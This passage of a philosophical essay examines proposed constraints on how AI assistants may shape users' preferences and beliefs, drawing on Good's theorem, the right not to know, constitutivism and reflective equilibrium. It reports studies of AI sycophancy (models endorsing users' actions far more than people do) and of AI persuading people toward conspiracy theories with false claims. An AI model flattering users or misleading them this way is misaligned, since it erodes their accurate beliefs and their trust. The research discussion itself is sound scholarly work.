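Here *e* is a piece of evidence she might see, *a* is an action, and EU is expected utility. The left side averages over the evidence, taking the best action in each case. It can't be lower than the right side, because she could always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway.

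For example, suppose that giving up red meat is worth 4 to Alice if she has the condition and −6 if she doesn't, and that carrying on as before is worth 0. If her probability of having the condition is 0.7, giving up red meat has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so without a test she gives it up. If she takes the home test, she expects a positive result with probability 0.58. After a positive result, she would give up red meat, with an expected value of about 2.4. After a negative result, giving it up would have an expected value of −1, so she would carry on as before and get 0. The test raises her expected value from 1 to about 1.4.

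But Alice does have the condition, and an assistant that knows this would expect the test to leave her worse off. Without the test, she gives up meat and gains 4. With it, she has a 30 percent chance of a false negative and gains only 2.8 on average. Good's theorem gives her a reason to want the result given her own beliefs, but it doesn't show that a better-informed assistant would serve her goals by providing it.

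The theorem also relies on several assumptions that real people often don't meet:

- The evidence is free. Reading every study on red meat would take Alice years.
- She will interpret it correctly, act on it, and can foresee that she will. If the assistant shows her only favourable studies and she thinks she is seeing them all, she may misread every one.
- Knowing affects her only through her choices. This fails if the knowledge is painful in itself or if other people react to it, as when an insurer asks for her results.
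- She maximises expected utility. Lara Buchak has shown that someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably decline free evidence.
- Her preferences stay the same when she learns something.

The last assumption is a particular problem for layered models. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) that a person who expects to be tempted may do better by avoiding free information. Suppose Alice believes that a single burger does serious harm, when in fact one does very little and only the habit is dangerous. Learning the truth wouldn't change her plan to avoid burgers, but each time she craved one, she could tell herself that one more would do little harm. She may therefore be more likely to stick to her plan if she stays mistaken.

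This weakens the case for correcting all of Alice's errors more than it weakens the case for not adding to them. The assistant could leave her exaggerated fear uncorrected without violating the constraint, but it couldn't instill that fear in her, even though a planner who cared only about her health might want it to.

### People who would rather not know

Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether a child has inherited the disease, but there is no cure, and most people at risk choose not to be tested. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 protects this choice. It entitles people to any information collected about their health and requires others to respect their wish not to be told.

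Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy supports such a right. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue that it doesn't, because people need information to run their own lives. Someone who knew he carried the gene might make different decisions about children or money. Roberto Andorno holds that deciding not to know can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Andorno's view seems more plausible for an informed adult who has considered what he is giving up, though less so if his ignorance puts somebody else at risk.

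Kanwal and Tran's constraint mostly allows for the right not to know. Imagine that Daniel thinks he has an even chance of carrying the gene, and his assistant has seen in his medical file that he does. Saying nothing leaves his error unchanged. But over the years he may talk himself into believing that he is probably fine, and the formula as written would count that against a silent assistant. Also, if the assistant readily passes on good news to other users, Daniel will learn his result from its silence. To prevent this, it would have to stay silent with everyone who asks not to know, whatever their results.

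Comforting illusions are a harder case, because people often want help keeping them. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically hold mildly inflated views of themselves and their futures. Other psychologists have disputed their evidence. But some beliefs clearly do help make themselves true. William James described a climber who can make a dangerous leap only if he is confident that he will make it.

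Suppose Alice puts her chance of finishing a marathon at 60 percent when it is really 40 percent. An encouraging assistant could raise her confidence to 80 percent, which would raise her real chance to 50 percent. Her belief would then be 30 points too high instead of 20, so the assistant would breach the constraint by helping her. It might help nearly as much by truthfully reminding her how hard she has trained. If that wouldn't work, it seems wrong to let the constraint prevent encouragement that she asked for.

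Beliefs central to a faith again raise the question of which standard of evidence to use. A woman may pray and fast because she believes that God hears her. Whether God exists is a factual question, at least as most believers understand it. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, and an assistant that left her belief alone would follow that advice. But she might ask it to help her strengthen her faith. Helping her could count as increasing her error if the standard allows only scientific evidence, but might not if it also allows testimony and religious experience. A designer who chooses between these standards takes a side in a long-standing dispute over what counts as evidence for religious belief.

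Other religious beliefs, such as that the earth is six thousand years old, are false by any ordinary standard. If this belief affects what she wants her children to learn, the constraint applies to it. The assistant could accurately explain what her church teaches, but it couldn't make her more confident that the teaching is true.

### Factual errors and moral disagreements

Kanwal and Tran exempt moral disagreement from the constraint, so that an AI doesn't treat people's values as mistakes. This requires separating facts from values, but many everyday beliefs contain both. If Alice thinks her brother was cruel to their mother, she is both describing what he did and condemning it. Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick", and Hilary Putnam argued that we often can't separate their descriptive and evaluative parts. Even "burgers are unhealthy" involves a judgement about how much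 risk is too much.

A designer could often separate out enough facts to work with, such as what the brother said and how large the risk is. Working with facts can achieve a lot. In Huckleberry Finn, Huck is surprised to realise that Jim misses his family as much as a white man would, which corrects a factual error and helps change how he sees Jim. But an AI that strengthened Huck's belief that slavery is right would still comply with the constraint if it got no facts wrong.

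The exemption makes sense if there are no moral facts, because then there is nothing to be mistaken about. Moral realists, who think there are such facts, would need a different reason. The lack of an agreed way to measure moral error is a weak one, because some factual questions, including religious ones, have the same problem, and hardly anyone now disputes that slavery was wrong. A better reason may be that a company's software shouldn't judge its users' values, even where the company is right. That reason would also count against letting the software correct their religion.

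### Approval is a poor guide to accuracy

Several recent studies suggest that developers can't rely on people to give higher ratings to AI systems that keep them well informed. If so, a separate constraint on accuracy becomes more important.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter users too much. When asked for advice, the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

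They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the critical one | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
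|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received criticism. Making the reply warmer and more human didn't change its effect on participants' judgement, and neither did telling them that a person had written it.

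The study compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so it is unclear how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right. The results are also hard to apply to epistemic integrity, because whether someone behaved well is largely a moral question. Kanwal and Tran's exemption would therefore cover much of what Cheng and colleagues found. The constraint might apply to some of the rest, since sycophantic replies were less likely to address the other person's perspective, and a user can be factually wrong about how somebody else feels.

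No later study repeats these experiments exactly, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern using a measure of factual accuracy. They gave one model four sets of instructions, then repeatedly challenged its answers to questions with known answers. The model ended up right 82 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60 percent with no special instructions, and 9 percent under the most sycophantic instructions. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than the version with no special instructions.

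Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they didn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and participants may have disliked that tone more than the model's independence. Participants didn't rate the more sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite sycophantic.

People may also choose sycophancy for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over several weeks and found that a majority chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought the advice was better. Some users seem to benefit from this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026),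 an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, includes reports that validation improved people's mental health. A meta-preference for comfort over accuracy can be sincere, but someone who thinks the comforting AI is objective, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, hasn't knowingly made that choice.

Warning people about sycophantic AI doesn't seem to be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, cite research in which warning labels changed how users saw a sycophantic AI without reliably reducing its influence on them. They instead trained models to simulate the people affected by a conflict and prefer replies that all of them could accept. In conflicts where readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, one model went from taking the user's side 75 percent of the time to 34 percent. Their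 method doesn't need a correct answer, so it could cover moral cases that epistemic integrity leaves out.

### Persuasion towards and away from the truth

Training an AI to be persuasive can also reduce its accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points for the instruction simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

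This suggests that a developer who rewards persuasion can expect more falsehoods, even if the goal is to get people to eat better. It doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, since models that make more claims may run out of good ones.

Facts can also persuade people out of false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello and Pennycook, 2026) reports that personalised conversations with AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that larger reductions were associated with factual argument rather than rapport or storytelling. An assistant that did this would do more than the constraint requires, by reducing error. Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about,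 then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Version of the AI | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard version | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

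In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Participants also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. But debunking produced very large changes in belief more often. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI debunked the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. When the AI later corrected its own false claims, belief fell below where it had started.

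The instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the harm and left debunking roughly as effective as before. But belief in these mostly false theories still rose by 4.6 points. Some of that rise may be due to the remaining false claims, and some to true claims the AI selected because they supported a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues restricted what the AI could say, which is a rule of honesty. Kanwal and Tran's constraint restricts the AI's effect on people's beliefs, so an AI that complied with it would have had to refuse to argue for the false theories.

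## Justifying the constraints from facts about people and from agency

Suppose Alice asks why her assistant must obey constraints she never chose. Its designer could point to facts about how people's preferences work, to wishes Alice already has about her own preferences, or to what it takes for anyone to act at all.

### What psychology can show

Kanwal and Tran start from three psychological claims, which they call axioms, and tie their constraints to them. An argument that relied on psychology alone would go like this:

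1. People have several layers of preference at once, and these can conflict.
2. People's preferences change.
3. People construct their preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with AI.
4. So an AI that treats someone's preferences as a single fixed target misdescribes her.
5. So an AI should obey the five constraints.

The first claim is plausible in the loose sense of "preference", though many participants in the phone experiment had little conflict for a constraint to limit. The second claim holds better for some layers than for others. Hunger changes what people want within hours, but Kanwal and Tran themselves describe abstract values as relatively persistent.

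The third claim also needs qualifying. People who choose between two things often come to value the chosen one more, but in later research cited by Kanwal and Tran, this happened mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. The effect probably applies better to Alice's choice between two unfamiliar salads than to her love for her sister. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing people's feeds made tiny changes to the emotional words in their posts. The experiment didn't measure what people wanted. Better evidence comes from a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

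These qualifications don't rescue the idea of a single fixed target, so step 4 looks sound. But step 5 doesn't follow, because a designer can accept all three claims and still hold that an AI should always do what the person now asks. Alice's layers conflict, so the designer lets her decide each time which one wins. Her preferences change, so the assistant ignores old instructions. Interaction shapes preferences, so the designer expects the assistant to affect what Alice wants, but still regards the resulting wishes as hers. Under this rule, the assistant orders the fast food. An advertiser could also accept the three claims and use them to sell burgers.

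Kanwal and Tran would probably agree, since they claim only that their constraints are consistent with the axioms. They also observe that schools and public health services shape people's preferences on purpose. These examples show that people accept some deliberate shaping, but they don't establish how much an AI may do.

### The premises that psychology leaves out

Each constraint needs a normative premise as well as a psychological one.

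| Constraint | What psychology contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Layers can conflict | Conflict is bad enough that an AI must limit it, even if the person doesn't mind |
| Reflective endorsement | People often regret what they wanted at the time | The later judgement has authority over the earlier one |
| Bounded influence | Interaction with AI changes what people want | A large or fast change is objectionable if an AI caused it |
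| Epistemic integrity | Preferences depend partly on beliefs | An AI shouldn't make beliefs less accurate, even if the person would be happier |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | An AI can misjudge what someone wants | When unsure, an AI should keep her options open, even if its best guess favours closing them |

Some of these premises are much stronger than others. An assistant that only wanted to serve Alice well would often keep her options open anyway. If it were fairly sure that she wanted to give up a gym membership she could never get back, and waiting a week would do little harm, it would do better to wait. Similarly, under the assumptions of Good's theorem, the goals Alice already has are enough to give her a reason to want evidence.

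Bounded influence is harder to support in this way. If a friend persuaded Alice in a single weekend to stop eating burgers, few people would object, but the constraint could forbid her assistant from doing the same. A defender can point out that the assistant belongs to a company with something to sell, that it talks to millions of people, and that Alice can't easily influence it in return. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern power and commercial interests, so they would do little to justify limiting the influence of an assistant that Alice owned and controlled herself.

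### Appealing to what the person wants

Franklin and colleagues and Armstrong look to the person herself for guidance on which of her preferences should count. This suggests a different argument for the constraints:

1. An AI should treat a person's preferences in the way she wants it to.
2. She wants her layers to agree, her beliefs to be accurate and the AI's influence on her to be limited.
3. The AI can find out that she wants this.
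4. So the AI should obey the corresponding constraints when it deals with her.

If this works, Alice can't complain that the constraints are somebody else's idea of how she should live. Some evidence supports the second premise. Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want their ethical views to be consistent, and describe this wish as a third-order preference.

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong sketches a way to use such wishes. The AI starts with the preferences that a person's choices reveal and corrects them for bias, but something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. In a well-known joke, a diner orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people wouldn't want to choose like this, so the AI could treat it as a mistake. But a guest who takes the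 second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, would also choose differently if somebody removed the largest slice. Like the diner, she breaks the rule that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available, but on reflection she would say that the rule shouldn't apply to her. Armstrong lets her higher-order judgement decide. That seems better than imposing consistency from outside, because the AI would then treat her politeness as a mistake.

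The third premise is doubtful because the AI's questions can influence the answers. Armstrong suggests that the AI could use only data it can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. This protects her from manipulation but ignores anything she has learned since.

The first premise is a normative claim, and Alice's wishes can't establish it. Someone who doubts that her wishes have authority will also doubt the authority of her wish that the assistant follow them. The designer must also decide how to combine wishes that conflict, and has to choose for Alice if she has no view about this. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), summarising Armstrong's wider research agenda, says it is "up to us" to build in the right assumptions and the process for combining preferences. Armstrong's sketch assumes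 that higher-order preferences always take priority over lower ones, a rule that Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, later rejected.

One can also easily slip from what people want to what they should want. Franklin and colleagues conclude that there is "a strong reason to have" a preference for influence that isn't manipulative. They may be right, but someone who relies on this claim is no longer deferring to people's actual preferences.

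### Three people who want something else

The second premise is true of some people and false of others.

Marta is a novelist who wants both solitude and constant company. She thinks the conflict is the source of her best work, and she would be horrified if an assistant resolved it. Her meta-preferences don't support a limit on inner conflict, so on this argument her assistant shouldn't apply one, which seems right. But Marta still needs some consistency in what she asks for. If she told the assistant both to leave her conflicts alone and to resolve them, and gave neither request priority, it couldn't do as she wished.

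Samuel believes that weighing his faith against evidence is a failing. He asks his assistant to hide articles that might make him doubt, and to invent reassuring evidence if he starts to waver. Armstrong lists the wish to keep one's religious beliefs among the things that are hard for an AI to model as a true preference plus noise. If epistemic integrity rests only on Samuel's meta-preferences, the assistant is allowed to lie to him about religion. It would still have to be accurate about his medicines if he wants to rely on evidence there. And if his beliefs affect how he treats his children, their interests give the assistant a reason to refuse his request, which his meta-preferences don't provide.

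Replying that Samuel wouldn't want this if he were better informed idealises his preferences by a standard he rejects, so the argument would no longer rest on what he actually wants.

Ruth grew up in a community that taught her not to trust her own judgement. She asks her assistant to do whatever her husband says, especially when she objects. The designer can't discount her request just because other people instilled the meta-preference behind it. Alice's parents taught her to care about her health, and hardly anyone chooses their first standards for judging their own desires. The designer therefore needs a way to tell acceptable teaching from unacceptable teaching. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's view that subliminal influence violates autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This would rule out hidden advertising, but it may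 not rule out Ruth's upbringing, because she may know exactly how she came to distrust herself and still approve of it.

If the designer overrides Ruth anyway, as many people would want, the justification must come from something other than her meta-preferences. The argument therefore supports constraints that users can switch on, or perhaps constraints that apply unless users switch them off, but not a fixed set for everyone.

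### Does a constraint have to approve of itself?

Each constraint can also be tested against itself. Reflective endorsement would pass if Alice, looking back on a year with an assistant that followed it, was glad that it had. The rule of always obeying the present self fails if Alice says, "Don't always do what I tell you", because the assistant can obey her only by giving up the rule.

Failing this test isn't always a defect. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, points out that a norm can recommend leaving its own jurisdiction without losing its authority. If pleasure were the right aim in life, for example, people might still have reason to stop aiming at it, because those who pursue it too deliberately tend to miss it. But if a constraint gets all its authority from Alice's approval, it loses that authority when she rejects it. Requiring a person's approval may be too strict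 a test for any complete account of their preferences. Armstrong suspects that people are contrarian enough to object to any summary of their preferences that an AI shows them.

Passing its own test proves little either, since a pamphlet that declares everything in it to be true passes however many errors it contains. Philosophers call this kind of self-certification bootstrapping. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) distinguishes rules that define a practice from rules that have to meet an independent standard. The rules of chess define what a legal move is, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are legal moves themselves. But a rule of inference has to lead to the truth, and nobody can show that it does by relying on the same rule.

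The constraints seem more like rules of inference. They are supposed to make an AI's influence acceptable, and we can ask whether they do. Self-approval therefore can't justify them, but it can be evidence for them if a bad constraint would probably not have won approval. If people who had lived under a strict influence limit mostly wanted to keep it, that would be some evidence for the limit. Approval from users whom an assistant had soothed into contentment would be very weak evidence.

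### Korsgaard and Velleman on what it takes to act

Constitutivism offers a way to justify norms without relying on what a particular person happens to want. On this view, some norms bind people simply because they are agents, meaning beings that act for reasons. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human consciousness is reflective, so a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it.
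2. Once she has stepped back, she can act only if she endorses the impulse as a reason.
3. What she can endorse depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as teacher, friend or Christian.
4. She needs such an identity because she is human, in the sense of being a reflective creature that can't act without reasons.
5. So if she is to act at all, she must value her own humanity.

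A squirrel that wants a nut goes after it, but Alice can notice that she wants a burger and ask whether that is a reason to order one. The strength of her craving doesn't answer the question, because she can also ask why a strong craving should count. She might decide that an athlete wouldn't order the burger, or that a person who enjoys life would.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, challenges the first two premises. He asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just observe what the rest of the person does. Alice might notice that she is eating potato chips and go on watching herself eat them. Korsgaard could reply that Alice isn't then acting in the full sense. This reply protects the argument but narrows its scope, since much of what people do with an AI is closer to eating chips than to deciding how to live. Nagel also asks why the reflective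 self must decide by reasons that apply generally. If Alice can endorse eating a burger tonight without taking any view about similar cases, her endorsement doesn't commit her to anything tomorrow.

The third premise allows terrible identities. G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could find his reasons in a code of strength and honour that requires him to do hideous things. People can also keep a practical identity without always acting on it. *Reflective deliberation*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of a teacher who can't think of herself as a teacher because she never turns up to her lectures. But missing one lecture needn't have that effect, and Korsgaard grants that someone can depart from an identity once, knowing that it will survive. Alice can therefore order a burger and still think of herself as an athlete, though perhaps not if she does so every night.

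The last two steps are also open to doubt. Alice may need her capacity for reflection to act, but people can need something without valuing it for its own sake. Someone who needs a car to get to work may value it only as a way to get there.

On J. David Velleman's related account, action by its nature aims at intelligibility, which means, roughly, that an agent does what makes sense to her given how she understands herself. If Alice thinks of herself as someone who looks after her health, ordering a burger every night will be hard for her to make sense of. But if she came to see herself as someone who never keeps to a diet, the burgers would make sense. As Ferrero notes, Velleman allows for several kinds of self-understanding, such as a story about one's life or a causal explanation of one's behaviour, and says that the aim of agency doesn't determine which to use. So Velleman's view gives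 Alice a reason to act in line with how she sees herself, but little guidance about how to see herself.

### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to all theories of this kind. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without trying to make herself into a unified person, someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim. Enoch asks why this person should care about being an agent.

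Enoch compares agency to a game. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is best, but a player has no reason to make that move if the building is about to collapse. Chess gives her reasons only if she has some reason to play it, and the rules can't supply that reason. Enoch thinks that the norms of agency likewise depend on having an independent reason to be an agent. In *Shmagency Revisited*, he adds that without such a reason, these norms may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

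Ferrero replies that agency isn't like a game because nobody can step outside it to ask whether to take part. Playing chess, leaving a game, wondering whether to play and arguing about whether to be an agent are all exercises of agency. A shmagent who asks for reasons is already doing what agents do. One who is indifferent to reasons can't raise the challenge, just as a parrot taught to recite it wouldn't be raising it. Enoch considers a half-hearted agent who takes part under protest, but Ferrero answers that even pretending is intentional.

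Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but denies that agency is inescapable, since people escape it every time they fall asleep. Giving up agency on purpose takes an exercise of agency, but leaving an office also takes an action inside the office, and people can still leave. He separates two versions of Enoch's question. An agent who asks whether to stop being one, for example by taking an anaesthetic or jumping on a grenade to save her comrades, is asking an ordinary practical question, and the norms of agency can answer it. A being that isn't an agent can't act for reasons, so in Silverstein's view it makes no sense to ask what reasons it has to become one.

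This reply depends on a close link between having a reason and being able to reason. Enoch seems to reject that link and allows that a being could have reasons it can't act on. If a reason for action simply is a consideration that bears on the aim of agency, as Silverstein proposes, Enoch's question is fully answered. But that is a substantial theory of what reasons are, and someone who doesn't already accept it can still find the norms of agency arbitrary.

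Even if Silverstein and Ferrero are right, their replies best protect a very thin idea of agency, the capacity to respond to reasons. Ferrero concedes that this idea may be too thin to yield substantive norms and that richer accounts, such as Korsgaard's or Velleman's, look more promising. But it is easier to reject a richer account while remaining an agent. Marta can accept that she acts for reasons and deny that she is trying to make herself into a unified person. She then has a different view of what acting well involves, which doesn't make her a shmagent in any puzzling sense. If Korsgaard says that Marta must be aiming at unity all the same, that claim needs a separate defence.

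### From Alice's agency to a duty on her assistant

Even if the argument from agency succeeds completely, it requires only that a person's attitudes hold together well enough for her to decide something and act on it. Someone who sets out for a restaurant and turns back every few steps, with no idea which way she means to go, may not meet this requirement. Alice, who craves burgers and plans to eat salads, does meet it. So do Marta and the extremist whose convictions have silenced his affection for his family. The argument therefore does not support a tight numerical limit on conflict between layers.

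Korsgaard's argument gives even less support to most of the other constraints. It requires people to endorse their impulses when they act, not to approve afterwards of how an AI treated them. An agent needs some idea of what she is doing, but she can act for reasons while believing many false things about nutrition. The argument also places no limit on how far her preferences may shift over a year.

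Also, if Alice must keep her attitudes minimally coherent to act, it doesn't follow that anyone else must help her, just as a bystander has no duty to help a chess player make legal moves. Making the assistant responsible for her coherence could even defeat the purpose, because on Korsgaard's account people become unified by deciding for themselves which impulses to endorse. An assistant that removed Alice's cravings before she noticed them would make her more coherent but leave her with less to decide.

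To show that the assistant has a duty, one needs a further premise, for example that it is wrong to damage someone's capacity to act for reasons unless she consents. Most people would accept this premise, and it would rule out an assistant that left Alice unable to question her impulses. But Alice's need for coherence doesn't establish the premise.

Korsgaard offers a way to fill this gap by arguing that people who value their own humanity must value everyone else's too, because reasons are essentially shareable. If so, the designer owes Alice respect simply because both are human. The step from one's own humanity to other people's is controversial, because the original argument was that a person can't act without valuing her own humanity, and a designer can act without valuing Alice's. The argument also places the duty on the designer. Whether an AI could have such a duty depends on whether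 it is an agent in the relevant sense. Even if it is, the argument from its own agency would first require the AI, not Alice, to be coherent.

The resulting duty would be closest to empowerment under uncertainty, although it would apply even when the assistant was certain what Alice wanted. It couldn't require the assistant to maximise her agency at every moment, because she may have good reason to go to sleep. It also wouldn't settle whether the assistant should order her the burger for dinner, because she could still reflect on her impulses and act for reasons either way.

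## Justifying the constraints by considered judgement and public agreement

People usually object to manipulative AI because they judge that something has gone wrong in particular cases, such as Bob and the conspiracy theories or Alice being soothed into eating badly. Few object because they hold a theory of agency. A designer could justify constraints similarly, by checking them against judgements about cases. John Rawls described a method for doing this, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it further. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

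The method starts from considered judgements, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that fit and explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she stops when they agree. In wide reflective equilibrium, the version Rawls and Daniels favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology.

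### A teacher and a therapist

Suppose a designer starts with the rule "An AI must never change a person's values", which would explain why converting Bob is wrong. She tests it on people whose jobs often involve changing what others care about.

| Case | Her judgement | The rule becomes "An AI must never shift a person's values unless..." |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher gets a willing student to love poetry | Fine, and an AI tutor could do the same | "...the person asks it to" |
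| The pupil is seven and never asked | Still fine | "...it does so openly, by giving reasons" |
| A therapist helps a client care less about his father's approval, mostly through exercises | Fine, though the exercises aren't reasons | "...it does so openly" |
| The therapist also openly wins him over to her politics | Wrong, because he came for something else | "...it does so openly and for a purpose that the person, or a child's parent, has accepted" |

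So far only the rule has changed, but a judgement can change too. The designer had thought it harmless for a meditation app to make its users less materialistic without telling them, since they would probably be happier. Her revised rule forbids this. She could add an exception, but she realises she would object if the app secretly made people more materialistic, even if that also made them happier, so she decides her original judgement about the app was wrong.

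Background theories can change the rule as well. If Kanwal and Tran are right that people form their preferences partly through interaction, no tutor could have obeyed the original "never". They also cite evidence that generative AI tools improve individuals' creative work while making the group's work less diverse. A teacher who passes on her love of one poet affects thirty pupils, but an AI tutor could pass it on to millions. The designer might therefore add a limit on steering everyone in the same direction, which she wouldn't have thought of by considering one teacher at a time.

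Her final rule differs from bounded influence because it allows or forbids a change according to whether the client came for it, however large or small it is. She might still want a numerical cap as a safeguard against violations of this rule, because it is hard to verify that an AI is being open.

### Starting from the wrong place

The designer's rule depends heavily on the judgements she began with. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a calm person with nothing to gain, one of whose considered judgements is that morality requires killing people at random. He carries out the method perfectly, and his final, coherent set of principles still requires it. If he isn't justified in believing this, carrying out the method perfectly isn't enough for justification. More realistically, a designer who is sure that wives should obey their husbands could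 reach an equilibrium in which Ruth's assistant should do exactly what her husband says.

One could try to exclude unreasonable judgements at the start. But this means deciding which judgements are unreasonable before considering the arguments, and most defenders of the method reject it for that reason. (*Reflective equilibrium is enough*, a reply to Kelly and McGrath, argues against such preselection.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other replies:

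- Carl Knight compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism. The scientist's findings may be unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure.
- Yuri Cath suggests that for someone who starts with beliefs radically different from ours, it may not be unreasonable to end up with a conclusion that seems perverse to us.
- T. M. Scanlon holds that one can accept that a person searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that he is justified in what he now believes. One can go back over his steps and ask where he went wrong.

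The method requires people to be calm, so a morality that kept everyone in terror would seem to prevent them from using it. But this requirement wouldn't rule out a morality that allowed an occasional killing, or one that required wives to obey their husbands, since a wife can obey without being terrified.

Scanlon's reply seems the best, but it largely concedes the point. Reaching equilibrium supports a constraint only if the judgements behind it already deserve some trust. The method is still useful because it exposes those judgements to counterexamples, and the arguments from psychology and agency also needed contested normative premises. But it is less reliable than it sounds. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If the designer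 had considered the therapist before the teacher, she might have arrived at a different rule.

The method also isn't neutral about the constraints, because it already gives weight to coherence and reflection. Daniels required a background theory to draw on judgements other than those that support the principle in question, since otherwise it would add no further support. A designer who defends reflective endorsement by saying that she endorses it on reflection has a similar problem. The method would also set aside what Nadia felt at the airport, which she regards as her best evidence, because she was upset at the time.

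This circularity is less serious for the inner-coherence constraint. The method requires coherence among a person's moral views, whereas the constraint concerns conflict among her wants. Marta, the novelist, can consistently hold that her desire for solitude should continue to conflict with her desire for company. She could therefore reach an equilibrium in which she rejects the constraint.

### Principles for people who disagree

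The designer may be satisfied with her equilibrium, but her assistant will serve people who have reached different ones, and many who have never tried to reach one. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Christian might support a rule against deceptive AI because lying is a sin, and a utilitarian might support the same rule because deception makes people worse off.

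Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is not to identify the true morality and build it into machines, because people reasonably disagree about morality and nobody should impose their own view on everyone else. Instead, designers should look for fair principles that people can accept despite their disagreements. He considers three ways to find them:

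- An overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights.
- A veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral views.
- Social choice, which combines people's views through voting or some other procedure.

Someone behind the veil, who might be Alice, Marta or Samuel, would presumably want protection from secret manipulation. She would have less reason to want a compulsory limit on inner conflict, since she might be Marta.

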